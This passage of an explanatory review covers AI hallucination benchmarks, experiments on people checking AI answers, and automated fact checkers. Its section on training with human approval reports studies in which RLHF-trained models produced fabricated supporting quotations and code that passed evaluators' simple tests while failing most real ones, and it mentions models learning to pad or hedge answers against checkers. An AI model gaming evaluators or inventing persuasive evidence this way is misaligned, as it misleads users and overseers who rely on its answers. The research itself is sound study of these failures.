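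This seems to offer only limited support for the idea that models get the general picture right and the specifics wrong, because annotators were told to mark the smallest stretch that contained the error, and the answers were short. The average flawed answer had 36 words and contained 1.35 marked stretches averaging 9.6 words each, so more than a third of its text was wrong.

The types of error varied by subject. In science, 93% of the marked stretches contradicted an established fact. In Islamic knowledge, 61% were problems with evidence, such as a wrong verse number, a saying credited to the wrong scholar or a claim that the sources didn't support. Outright inventions made up 29% of the errors in geography and 11% overall. A checker with limited time would therefore do well to start with the citations in a religious answer and the place names in a geographical one. A quick lookup won't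 catch every error, because Bekhouche and colleagues also count wrong causes and confused definitions as contradictions of fact.

The share of answers containing an error rose with length, from 20% for answers of five words or fewer to 59% for those of 16 to 30 words. Beyond 30 words, it stayed above 50% but rose no further. Each extra statement gives a model another chance to make a mistake, which is a reason to distrust unrequested supporting detail.

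### Questions about things that do not exist

Questions with no true answer directly test whether a model invents facts. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, built 62,411 plausible names by recombining parts of real ones, including terms such as "entermolecule chemistry" and events such as the "Delta Air train crash". They kept a name only if it appeared nowhere in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Since these things don't exist, they counted any response other than abstaining as a hallucination.

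The wording of the question made a large difference. When Jung and Gonen asked six widely used small models whether an invented thing existed, the models treated it as real 16% of the time, compared with 33% when asked what it meant. They also tested larger and newer models on a subset of the names. Gemini 3.6 Flash failed 6% of the questions about whether invented terms existed and 42% of the questions about what they meant. It did worse than its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, in seven of the eight combinations of question and name type.

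Gemini 3.6 Flash also invented a meaning for a fake term more often than it invented a date (42% against 14%). Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about meaning leaves more room for a plausible answer. The pattern doesn't hold for every model, but it is some evidence against the hypothesis that inventions show up in specifics, because a made-up definition may contain no name or number to look up. The best check is whether the term exists, but a user who supplied the term may not think to check it.

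Jung and Gonen then compared invented names with real ones. They called a real concept rare if it occurred at most 15 times in the document collection and common if it occurred at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question and name type, a model's rate of abstaining on invented names correlated strongly with its rate on rare real ones (0.78, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and weakly with that on common ones (0.31). Models therefore treat rare real things much like invented ones. The comparison doesn't give an error rate for rare facts, because a model that answers a question about a rare thing may well be right.

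The *long tail* is the large set of facts that each appear rarely in training data. Studies from 2023 found that models invent more when asked about these facts, and newer work shows that larger models remember more of them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 93 downloadable models on obscure facts. Model size, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned), accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. The paper argues that better training can't reduce the number of parameters needed to store facts. A small model may therefore match a larger one on reasoning tests but recall far fewer obscure details, such as part numbers.

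Larger models aren't reliably better at abstaining when they don't know something. In Qwen 3, one of the model families Jung and Gonen tested, abstention generally improved with size up to 14 billion parameters, then got worse at 32 billion. The 32-billion model gave dates for 33% of invented events and other named things, compared with 10% for the 14-billion model. Specialised training had mixed effects. The medical model MedGemma made things up much less than the general model it came from, but the legal model SaulLM answered 90% of questions about fake legal terms, compared with 64% for its general counterpart. All of these models are small, and the commercial tools that lawyers use may behave differently.

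A model that declines to answer can still include a falsehood, and its admission of ignorance can make the falsehood more believable. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which a model had abstained. In 23 of them, the model had added specific claims about something related, and 11 of those 23 contained false information. Mistral 7B replied that the "Delta Air train crash" was not a widely known incident, then described a supposed collision involving a shuttle train at Los Angeles airport and gave an exact date.

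### Accuracy and abstention

Tests of short factual questions have to decide what an "I don't know" is worth. *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of an OpenAI test, has 1,000 questions with a single indisputable answer each, and it reports an F1 score. F1 combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it attempts:

F1 = 2 × right answers ÷ (all questions + attempted questions)

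*Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of leading models, describes abstaining under F1 as "neither free nor fatal". Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. Its F1 is 120/180, or 67%. One more guess adds 1 to the denominator and, if right, 2 to the numerator, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score, which for this model is about 33%. F1 therefore still rewards some guesses that are probably wrong, though it discourages those least likely to be right.

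SimpleQA is now too easy to separate good models when they can use search. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) found near-perfect performance once models could use tools, and recommends its test only for measuring recall without tools. On the original SimpleQA, GPT-5 with search reached 95%, and about 3% of that test's reference answers are probably wrong. A current model with search switched on should seldom get a single well-documented fact wrong.

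Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a harder test of memory called AA-Omniscience. It covers business, the humanities and social sciences, science and engineering, health, law, and software. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero.

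The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, mistakenly describes it as a share of all answers. The article's own figures for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of the same total. The table below converts the published figures into shares of all questions. Its last column gives wrong answers as a share of the answers that were clearly right or wrong.

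| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong among clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 54% | 40% | 6% | 88% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 43% | 33% | 24% | 58% | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |

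The last column matters most to a reader who already has an answer from a model. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a much higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 4.5, but their clear answers were wrong equally often. Gemini answered more questions correctly and declined fewer. A model with little knowledge can also have a very low hallucination rate if it declines most questions. In Artificial Analysis' results for the first version, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%.

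A model can score higher on accuracy just by guessing more. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured. Out of every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 got about two more right than Fable 5 and about two more wrong, so its net score didn't change.

Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, improved in both respects. It had a net score of 67 and 79% accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which implies that it got about 12% of the questions wrong, half of Fable 5.1's share. The two models were tested on different versions. For the new version, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added others and repaired faulty ones. Most models score lower on it, so an easier test probably doesn't explain the improvement. Memorisation probably doesn't either, since 86 models scored almost the same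 on the public questions as on the private ones.

Google's models show the largest change in abstention. Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it gives a wrong answer to at most 4 questions in 100, but it also answers fewer questions. The three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to settings of Fable 5.2, so Argon can't have got more than about two thirds of the questions right, and it must have declined or only partly answered roughly a third. Bluffing on short questions has shrunk more than any other weakness since 2025, as one would expect if Kalai and colleagues are right that developers can train it away.

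### Sources that exist but don't support the claim

Search has helped less with answers that need several facts and a source for each. For *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A model playing the user then asked follow-up questions. Outside programming, the tested model had to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge split the responses into *atomic claims*, statements that can each be true or false on their own, and checked whether each source existed and whether its full text supported the claim.

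Claude Opus 4.5, the best performer, failed on about 60% of claims without search and about 30% with it. GPT-5.2 with search also failed on roughly 30%. Fan and colleagues found that unsupported claims were still common with search, which the theory of one-off facts doesn't explain.

One of the paper's examples cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper exists, and every detail of the citation is correct. But SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time, so only checking whether the source supports the claim exposes the error.

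The share of false statements is probably lower than the 30% failure rate, because a true statement with the wrong source also counts as a failure. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from the research questions, it agreed with human annotators 97% of the time on whether the source was right, but only 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The two humans agreed with each other on 92.5% of the judgements about support. Both leading models date from late 2025. Newer models recall far more facts, as the AA-Omniscience scores show, but they don't necessarily read sources more accurately.

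In programming, the details that can be checked are the names of software packages and functions. Fan and colleagues looked for instructions to install packages that don't exist, imports of missing components, and calls to functions with invented names or options. For example, a model might call "read_jsonl" in pandas, a popular data library that has no such function. These errors are easier to catch than a misread court decision, because a program that calls a missing function stops with an error message when it reaches that line.

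### Whether wrong details go with wrong conclusions

To measure whether wrong details indicate a wrong conclusion, researchers would sort answers by whether the main point is right, then compare how often the supporting details are wrong in each group. The rates of 30% and 2% used earlier to illustrate Bayes' rule were invented, and none of these tests provides real ones. HalluTruthQA-4K comes close to providing them because its experts judged both the main answer and the supporting statements, but its basic label groups answers that are wrong throughout with right answers that contain one wrong date.

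Some results suggest that errors occur together. When a model accepts a question's false assumption that an invented event took place, it gets the date, place and description wrong at once, so checking any of them would expose the whole answer. Fan and colleagues also found that models made more errors later in a conversation, which they attribute to early mistakes carrying forward. An error in the first response is therefore a reason to doubt the later ones.

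Other results show that an answer can reach the right conclusion despite a wrong detail. The answer about al-Hajj gave the wrong verse number but got the main point right. Only 22% of the flawed answers in HalluTruthQA-4K contained a second marked error, so a flawed short factual answer often has just one mistake. That figure understates how far errors spread, because the experts marked an entirely unusable answer as a single error.

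A response can also reach a wrong conclusion when every detail in it would pass a check. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, examined 800 exchanges from real conversations with chatbots between April and August 2023 and found errors in 251 responses (31%). Of these, 157 conflicted with known facts, 85 conflicted with what the user had asked, and 9 contradicted themselves or the earlier conversation. Checking against outside records would therefore miss the main fault in 94 of the 251 flawed responses, more than a third.

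One user in that collection asked whether an object falling from 100 metres hits the ground with the same energy that it gains by being lifted to that height. The model gave the same formula for both, mass times gravity times height, but concluded that the energies differ. Looking up the formula would not have caught the error, because the formula was right. Ren and colleagues classed this as a conflict with fact, so their 157 factual errors include some that come from bad inference. In another user's puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball, the model wrote the right equation and then simplified it wrongly. Questions about mathematics and numbers had the highest error rate of any topic, at 60%, and checking those answers means redoing the working.

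The equivalent share in HalluTruthQA-4K is much smaller, with faulty logic making up 1.1% of the marked errors and irrelevant or unintelligible responses another 1.5%. Part of the gap must come from the models, since chatbots in 2023 were worse than current ones at following instructions and at arithmetic, but the questions probably account for more of it. Experts wrote the Arabic questions to have one verifiable answer, and a question such as which city was a capital of culture in 2024 requires recall rather than reasoning. Chatbot users also ask for explanations, calculations and advice. The share of errors that a detail check can catch therefore depends heavily on the task, and a figure from a factual quiz will be too optimistic for most other work.

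Neither study has a category for omissions. Annotators mark errors in what a response says, so a medical answer that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction could pass as sound in both. The annotators in the study of real conversations also agreed only moderately about which responses contained errors (0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests that the details of a response often didn't settle whether it was wrong, even for trained annotators with time to think.

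### From test scores to everyday use

A benchmark's error rate rarely matches the rate an ordinary user will see. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, drew its test of memory from questions that reflect the interests of many real users, but kept only those that models found hard. The scores therefore understate models' accuracy on everyday questions. Every answer must also appear in Wikipedia, which excludes facts found only in the court dockets, parts catalogues and equipment manuals where specialists do much of their checking. Models probably know those facts less well, so the scores may overstate their accuracy on specialised work.

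Error rates can depend more on the topic than on the model. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of around 1%, even without search, on LongFact, a test that asks for long answers about well-documented subjects. The more recent Claude Fable 5.2 got 13% of its clear answers wrong on AA-Omniscience. The same model could therefore be reliable on the French Revolution but unreliable on the maintenance schedule of an obscure pump.

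Testers also phrase their questions more carefully than users do. A benchmark question normally has an answer, states its terms correctly and contains no false assumptions. Jung and Gonen's results show how much a false assumption in the question matters. They also noticed that commercial chatbots that search the web before answering often recognise an invented name, because the search returns nothing. They expect search to help less with rare terms that return a few matches, in languages other than English, and in hospitals or security agencies that can't send their questions to a search engine.

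All of these tests concern text, and their error rates don't carry over to generated images and video. Language models have become more reliable mainly by abstaining, which is hard to do in a picture. A written description of a tank can omit the number of road wheels if the model has no reliable answer, but an image of the tank from the side has to show some number of wheels unless a wall or dust hides them. A guess will look as realistic as the rest of the tank.

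## Experiments with people checking AI answers

Checking details only helps if someone thinks to do it. In experiments, people who judge AI answers often miss false details that a lookup would expose, even when the answers concern their own work. They are better at noticing that an answer has missed the point. Some kinds of AI assistance make their judgments more accurate, while others mainly make them agree with the AI.

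### Scientists judging answers about their own papers

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists checked AI answers about their own papers, which gave them about as much of an advantage as human checkers could have. Ten scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center, with 10 to 45 years of experience, each chose three papers they had written and asked twelve questions about them. An AI system found relevant sentences in the papers, and Mixtral 8x7B, a fairly small open model, used them to write the answers. In a two-hour session, each scientist read the answers for the first time and commented aloud on anything that seemed wrong. They then judged the answers with a checklist of about 30 questions, which the research team had built from errors in 68 earlier answers. One item on the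 checklist was whether every part of a citation was correct, including the authors, year, title and DOI.

Before seeing the checklist, only one scientist noticed invented citation information. The paper's example is a scientist who spotted mistakes in their own name. With the checklist, eight scientists noticed it according to the paper's table, but only five according to its text, with no explanation for the difference. Counting the three others who found related faults, such as missing tables or findings credited to the wrong source, would make eight, but the table seems to list those faults in separate rows. So at least half of the scientists found a type of error that almost all of them had missed on their first reading.

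The last column below appears to count scientists who found further errors with the checklist, which would explain why some figures fall to zero.

| Type of error | Found unprompted (of 10) | Found with the checklist (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstood the question | 8 | 1 |
| Right in outline, wrong in details | 8 | 2 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
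| Invented citation information | 1 | 8 (5 named in the text) |

The scientists compared the answers with their papers and looked closely at numbers, tables and equations, but only one of the ten set out to check citations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that the others didn't know models invent citations, and that checking bibliographic details takes too long in a short session. People who know a subject well seem to focus on the substance of an answer rather than on details like DOIs, which anyone with a library catalogue can check.

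The top rows of the table are evidence against the hypothesis that models get the general picture right and invent the specifics. All ten scientists found that the system had misinterpreted a paper, and eight found that it had missed the main point. One asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics and got a mostly accurate account of their properties and uses. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said, "but it's not the question that was asked." Another asked about the limits of a method for modelling satellites. The answer discussed computational demands but left out the paper's central problem, the exponential growth in the number of satellite combinations. Checking the details in either answer would not have revealed the problem.

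Some wrong details did point to a wider failure. While building the checklist, the team had asked the system about "BVI noise", the sound a rotor blade makes when it hits the swirling air left by another blade. BVI stands for blade-vortex interaction, but the system expanded it as "Boundary Value Problem" and discussed the wrong kind of sound source. A reader who knew nothing about helicopters might have noticed that the phrase doesn't fit the abbreviation, and would have been right to distrust the rest. Other answers cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables.

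An outsider would have found it harder to catch the error in an answer about what a diffractive optic is. The answer said that the device works by reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion, when it actually works by diffraction. All four are real processes, so checking that the terms exist would not have revealed the error.

The study counts scientists who found at least one error of each type, not the errors they missed, so it can't provide a detection rate. With ten people, a result of one in ten is compatible with a true share from under 1% to about 45%. Everyone used the checklist on a second reading, and no comparison group reread the answers without it, so rereading may explain part of the improvement. Rereading probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, because it should also have turned up more errors of other kinds. The counts for invented numbers and misused terms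 didn't rise, even though the checklist asked about both.

The scientists found the checklist tiring, which limits its use in everyday work. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest having software check citations and page numbers while experts look for errors of meaning. Current models would probably misread papers less often than Mixtral did, so the ratio of the two kinds of error may have changed.

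### Research that raises confidence in wrong answers

Most people who check an AI answer know less about the subject than those scientists did. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested 106 UK freelancers on 48 questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants used a slider to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct, then did so again after reading GPT-4's answer and argument. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a last estimate. The researchers had told them that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

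Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and still more confident after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they could partly tell the two apart. But their final accuracy was about 74%, and they would have scored 75% by agreeing with GPT-4 every time.

Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict GPT-4's answer and had taken this as evidence for it. One, who wrongly accepted its answer to a question about hearsay, wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

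Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, and it is stronger evidence if the search would probably have exposed a wrong answer. Suppose a source is right 75% of the time, and a skilled researcher would expose 90% of its errors without ever rejecting a correct answer. If that researcher finds nothing wrong, the chance that the answer is right rises to about 97%. If a beginner who would expose only 20% of the errors finds nothing wrong, it rises to about 79%. The participants seem to have overestimated how thorough their searches were.

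Half of the participants also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its own answer. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. Subject experts examined the lists for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

The longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), includes an example of a useful check and a useless one. Participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*, so looking up those two words would largely settle the question. GPT-4 suggested this, but it also suggested checking whether the opening words meant "At the funeral, I". Both options began with the same words, so that check couldn't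 favour either. A participant who found that GPT-4 was right about the opening might still have trusted its conclusion more. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for any one claim often made participants more confident in the whole answer.

The second wave of participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose after research. Another ten people worked with a search engine and never saw GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, the same as the groups with AI help, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that working without AI is better, but the wide range suggests that some people are much better at this kind of research than others.

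The researchers attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The experiment can't fully separate this bias from reasonable trust in a source that participants knew was usually right. The participants were also laypeople answering questions chosen to be hard for them, and experts might do better.

In an earlier experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 freely before answering. They scored 71%, while the model alone scored 75%. Those who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better than the others when the model's own answer was wrong, though not significantly better overall. Recchia and colleagues then read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant had got the model to contradict itself,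 pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model had simply changed its answer. People can look for contradictions without consulting an outside record, but this won't reveal an error that the model repeats consistently.

These results are less encouraging than those of a well-known 2022 experiment, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a model outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its transcripts and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted what the model told them, though harder questions could also have led to longer conversations. If the first explanation is right, the benefit of combining people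 and models will shrink as models come to know nearly everything their users know.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found one form of AI help that improved people's judgement without making them defer to the AI. Their paper, *Human-AI Complementarity*, used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, which careful human raters had labelled accurate or inaccurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. Its verdicts were right 88% of the time, compared with 75% for people recruited online who did their own research without its help.

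People could still help where the AI was unsure. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority view among human raters.

Separate groups of raters then judged these difficult sentences, and each group saw different parts of the AI's output. The researchers spread people from the first experiment evenly across the groups. The table compares each group's accuracy with that of unaided raters, who were right about 71% of the time when the AI's verdict was right and 62% when it was wrong.

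| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | Rose to 79% | No clear change (64%) |
| Verdict only | Rose | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Rose | Fell |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | Rose to 86% | Fell |
| All of these plus confidence | Rose to 84% | Fell |
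| Two opposing cases | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters agreed with correct verdicts most often when they also saw the AI's reasoning, but seeing it led them to accept more incorrect verdicts, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Only search results with quotations significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%.

The quotations were useful because software had confirmed that each one appeared on the web page, so raters only had to check whether it supported the AI's verdict. The AI could find the right page but draw the wrong conclusion from it, so its quotations could be useful even when its verdict was wrong.

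Sending the 280 uncertain sentences to unaided people and leaving the rest to the AI raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%. When people had quotations to help them, accuracy reached 91.3%. The improvement was small because those sentences made up only 15% of the set. It may be even smaller on new material, since the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on. Some of the raters who had quotations had also taken part before, and practice made a large difference.

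When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75% to 83%. The quotations no longer significantly improved accuracy, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made raters less accurate than they were alone. An experiment on beginners may therefore overstate how much AI help would benefit professional fact-checkers.

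Recchia's participants read GPT-4's conclusion and argument before they began their research, and the DeepMind results suggest that this was part of the problem. A checker could avoid this by looking at the evidence first, but people reading a chatbot's answer usually see the conclusion first, so a second person could check the citations without seeing the argument they support.

### Training models on human approval

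Checkers' mistakes can also affect the models they check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a *reward model* to predict which outputs people will approve, then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people approve wrong answers that sound convincing, this training could teach the language model to produce more of them.

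In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could catch errors made by small models from 2023. Participants had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their errors harder to catch. For questions about passages, the share of wrong answers that participants accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

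The programs illustrate the danger of checks that an author can predict. Evaluators tended to write a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Before this training, incorrect programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, they could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set but was easier to reject because its error was obvious.

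Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF was responsible. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that, during training, it had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model did not receive the passages, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right.

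Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two passage experiments with a newer model, the full passages and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the pattern of rising reward with falling accuracy disappeared. The pattern also didn't appear when they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, although accuracy then hardly rose above chance. The original result therefore seems fragile. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, and they accept that training on human approval can in principle reward misleading people. The original experiment is still good evidence that people under time pressure accept more wrong answers from a model trained to satisfy a judge that can't check the answers, but it is much weaker evidence that normal training produces such models.

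### Why detail persuades

In one of Wen's examples, the model was asked about free access to research journals. Before RLHF, it defended its wrong answer with a vague argument about publishers' costs. After RLHF, it defended the same answer with purported quotations that included named researchers, years, percentages and sums in billions of dollars. Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated. The evaluator accepted the answer and wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The evaluator could easily have checked the figures against the passage, but seems to have found them convincing enough not to.

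Psychologists found similar effects long before chatbots. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people to estimate the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people within a year, and asked others about an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an earthquake in California is only one of the ways such a flood could happen. Adding a detail can make a story easier to imagine, even though it can never make it more probable.

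In *Trivial Persuasion in the Courtroom* (1989), Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus tested how trivial details in testimony affect mock jurors. Participants read about a criminal trial in which a witness gave either specific or vague testimony about minor matters, such as what someone had bought in a shop. The specific testimony influenced their judgements of guilt more, even when the details had little to do with the crime. The jurors appear to have assumed that a witness who remembered small things must also remember important ones well. But in a 1981 study of a staged theft, Gary Wells and Michael Leippe found that witnesses who correctly identified the thief tended to remember less about their surroundings than witnesses who picked the wrong person.

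A checkable detail from a person is some evidence of honesty, partly because a liar who gives one risks being exposed. Details also make a story more convincing, so Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher proposed in 2014 that liars offer details that are hard to verify. A liar might describe a conversation with a stranger, for example, and avoid mentioning a purchase that left a receipt. In their experiment, people who told the truth included more checkable details than people who lied. Later reviews of many such experiments found a real but modest difference.

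A language model includes a docket number in a court opinion because court opinions have docket numbers, whether or not it has any information about the case. The invented "Varghese" opinion had a docket number, named judges and citations to other decisions. A human forger would have had good reason to leave these out, since checking them could expose the forgery, but a language model runs no such risk. Readers who have learned from dealing with people that specific claims are usually reliable will trust such a document too much.

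The same lack of restraint makes a model's inventions easier to expose than a careful liar's, if somebody looks them up. This advantage may not last. Developers already train models to avoid wrong answers, and a model penalised only for details that fail a check could learn to be vague instead of accurate. Its answers would then contain fewer errors that a lookup could find, but wouldn't necessarily be more reliable.

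### Recognising AI-made images

Realistic detail also makes pictures persuasive, and most people are poor at telling AI-made images from photographs by eye. Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid reported in 2022 that participants sorted real and AI-made faces correctly 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. Another group, who had learned what faults to look for and received feedback after each answer, reached 59%. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger Microsoft experiment in which more than 12,500 online quiz players made about 287,000 judgements and were right 62% of the time. They did best with portraits and worst with landscapes and city scenes, the images geolocation most often deals with. Few viewers know what a particular ridge should look like, so they are unlikely to notice an invented one unless they compare it with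 a map.

Specialists do better when the images belong to their own field. In *Organic or Diffused* (2024), Ha and colleagues asked people to distinguish human artwork from AI-made images. Ordinary participants were right about 59% of the time, professional artists about 75%, and a small group of artists experienced in identifying AI images about 83%. The result may not carry over to weapons analysts or geolocators, who have a different kind of knowledge.

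Natural ability and brief training both help people spot AI-made faces. Gray and colleagues (2025) compared typical viewers with "super-recognisers", people who are exceptionally good at remembering faces. Without training, typical viewers identified 31% of the AI-made faces and super-recognisers 41%. After five minutes of instruction on common faults, such as odd hairlines or the wrong number of teeth, comparable groups identified 51% and 64%. Such training becomes less useful as developers fix the faults it teaches people to look for.

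All of these experiments tested judgement by eye, which is only part of what an OSINT analyst does. Comparing a skyline with a satellite photograph doesn't depend on how realistic the skyline looks, so these accuracy figures can't be used to estimate how often geolocation would expose a fake. The tasks were also easier than everyday viewing in one way, because participants knew that some of the images were fake and their only task was to look for them.

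## Tests of automated fact checkers

Software can look up every claim in a text, which few people have time to do. In recent tests, the best programs agreed with human labels on 83% to 89% of claims, but one of the best accepted about a third of the unsupported claims. Models trained to get high scores from such programs have sometimes learned to say less or to pad their answers with safe facts.

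### From a text to a score

Most automated checkers follow a method that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied to short biographies written by language models. A model first splits the biography into atomic claims. The program then retrieves passages from Wikipedia, its reference record, and a model judges whether they support each claim. The score is a fraction:

FActScore of a response = supported atomic claims ÷ all atomic claims

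A model's overall score is the average over all the responses in which it didn't decline to answer.

Suppose a model writes that Ana Kovač was a Croatian engineer, born in Split in 1931, who designed a tram bridge. That sentence contains five claims, about her nationality, profession, birthplace, birth year and bridge. If Wikipedia supports everything except the year, the response scores 4/5, or 80%. A response containing only the claim that she was an engineer would score 100%, a weakness that Min and colleagues acknowledged. Their formula also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death.

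Checking each piece of information in a sentence separately is worthwhile because a single sentence often mixes truth and error. In 2023, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences combined supported and unsupported ones. Human checkers cost about $4 per biography. The automated checker's overall score for a model came within two percentage points of the human score, but a checker can match the overall score and still misjudge many individual pieces of information if its misses and false alarms cancel out.

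SAFE, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, discards irrelevant claims, and runs up to five searches for each of the rest. Its designers also introduced a score, F1@K, that penalises saying too little. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) adopts it because a model could otherwise raise its accuracy by repeating one correct fact. K is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain:

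precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

recall = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With K set at 20, an answer with five claims, all supported, has perfect precision but 25% recall, so it scores 40%. An answer with 25 claims, 20 of them supported, scores 89%. Choosing K is difficult. Researchers often use the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing, so the score depends on which other models they include. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that changing the set of models could move F1@K by more than 10 points for identical answers.

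Later checkers split responses into claims differently. *VERISCORE* (2024) extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out opinions and advice. When three annotators compared its claims with SAFE's, they preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 comparisons. Such checkers can take more than 100 seconds per response, so Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues trained one small model, *VeriFastScore* (2025), to extract and judge all the claims together.

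### Agreement, misses and cost

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three checkers with human judgements of 786 claims from biographies. FActScore agreed with the human majority on 70% of claims and cost 2 cents per response. SAFE agreed on 84% but cost 49 cents and took nearly half an hour when run one step at a time. The paper's own checker, BAFE, agreed on 89% for 7 cents. It checks each claim against a Wikipedia page and runs a single web search only if the page doesn't support the claim. More searching didn't help SAFE, which often retrieved the same pages again or distracting ones.

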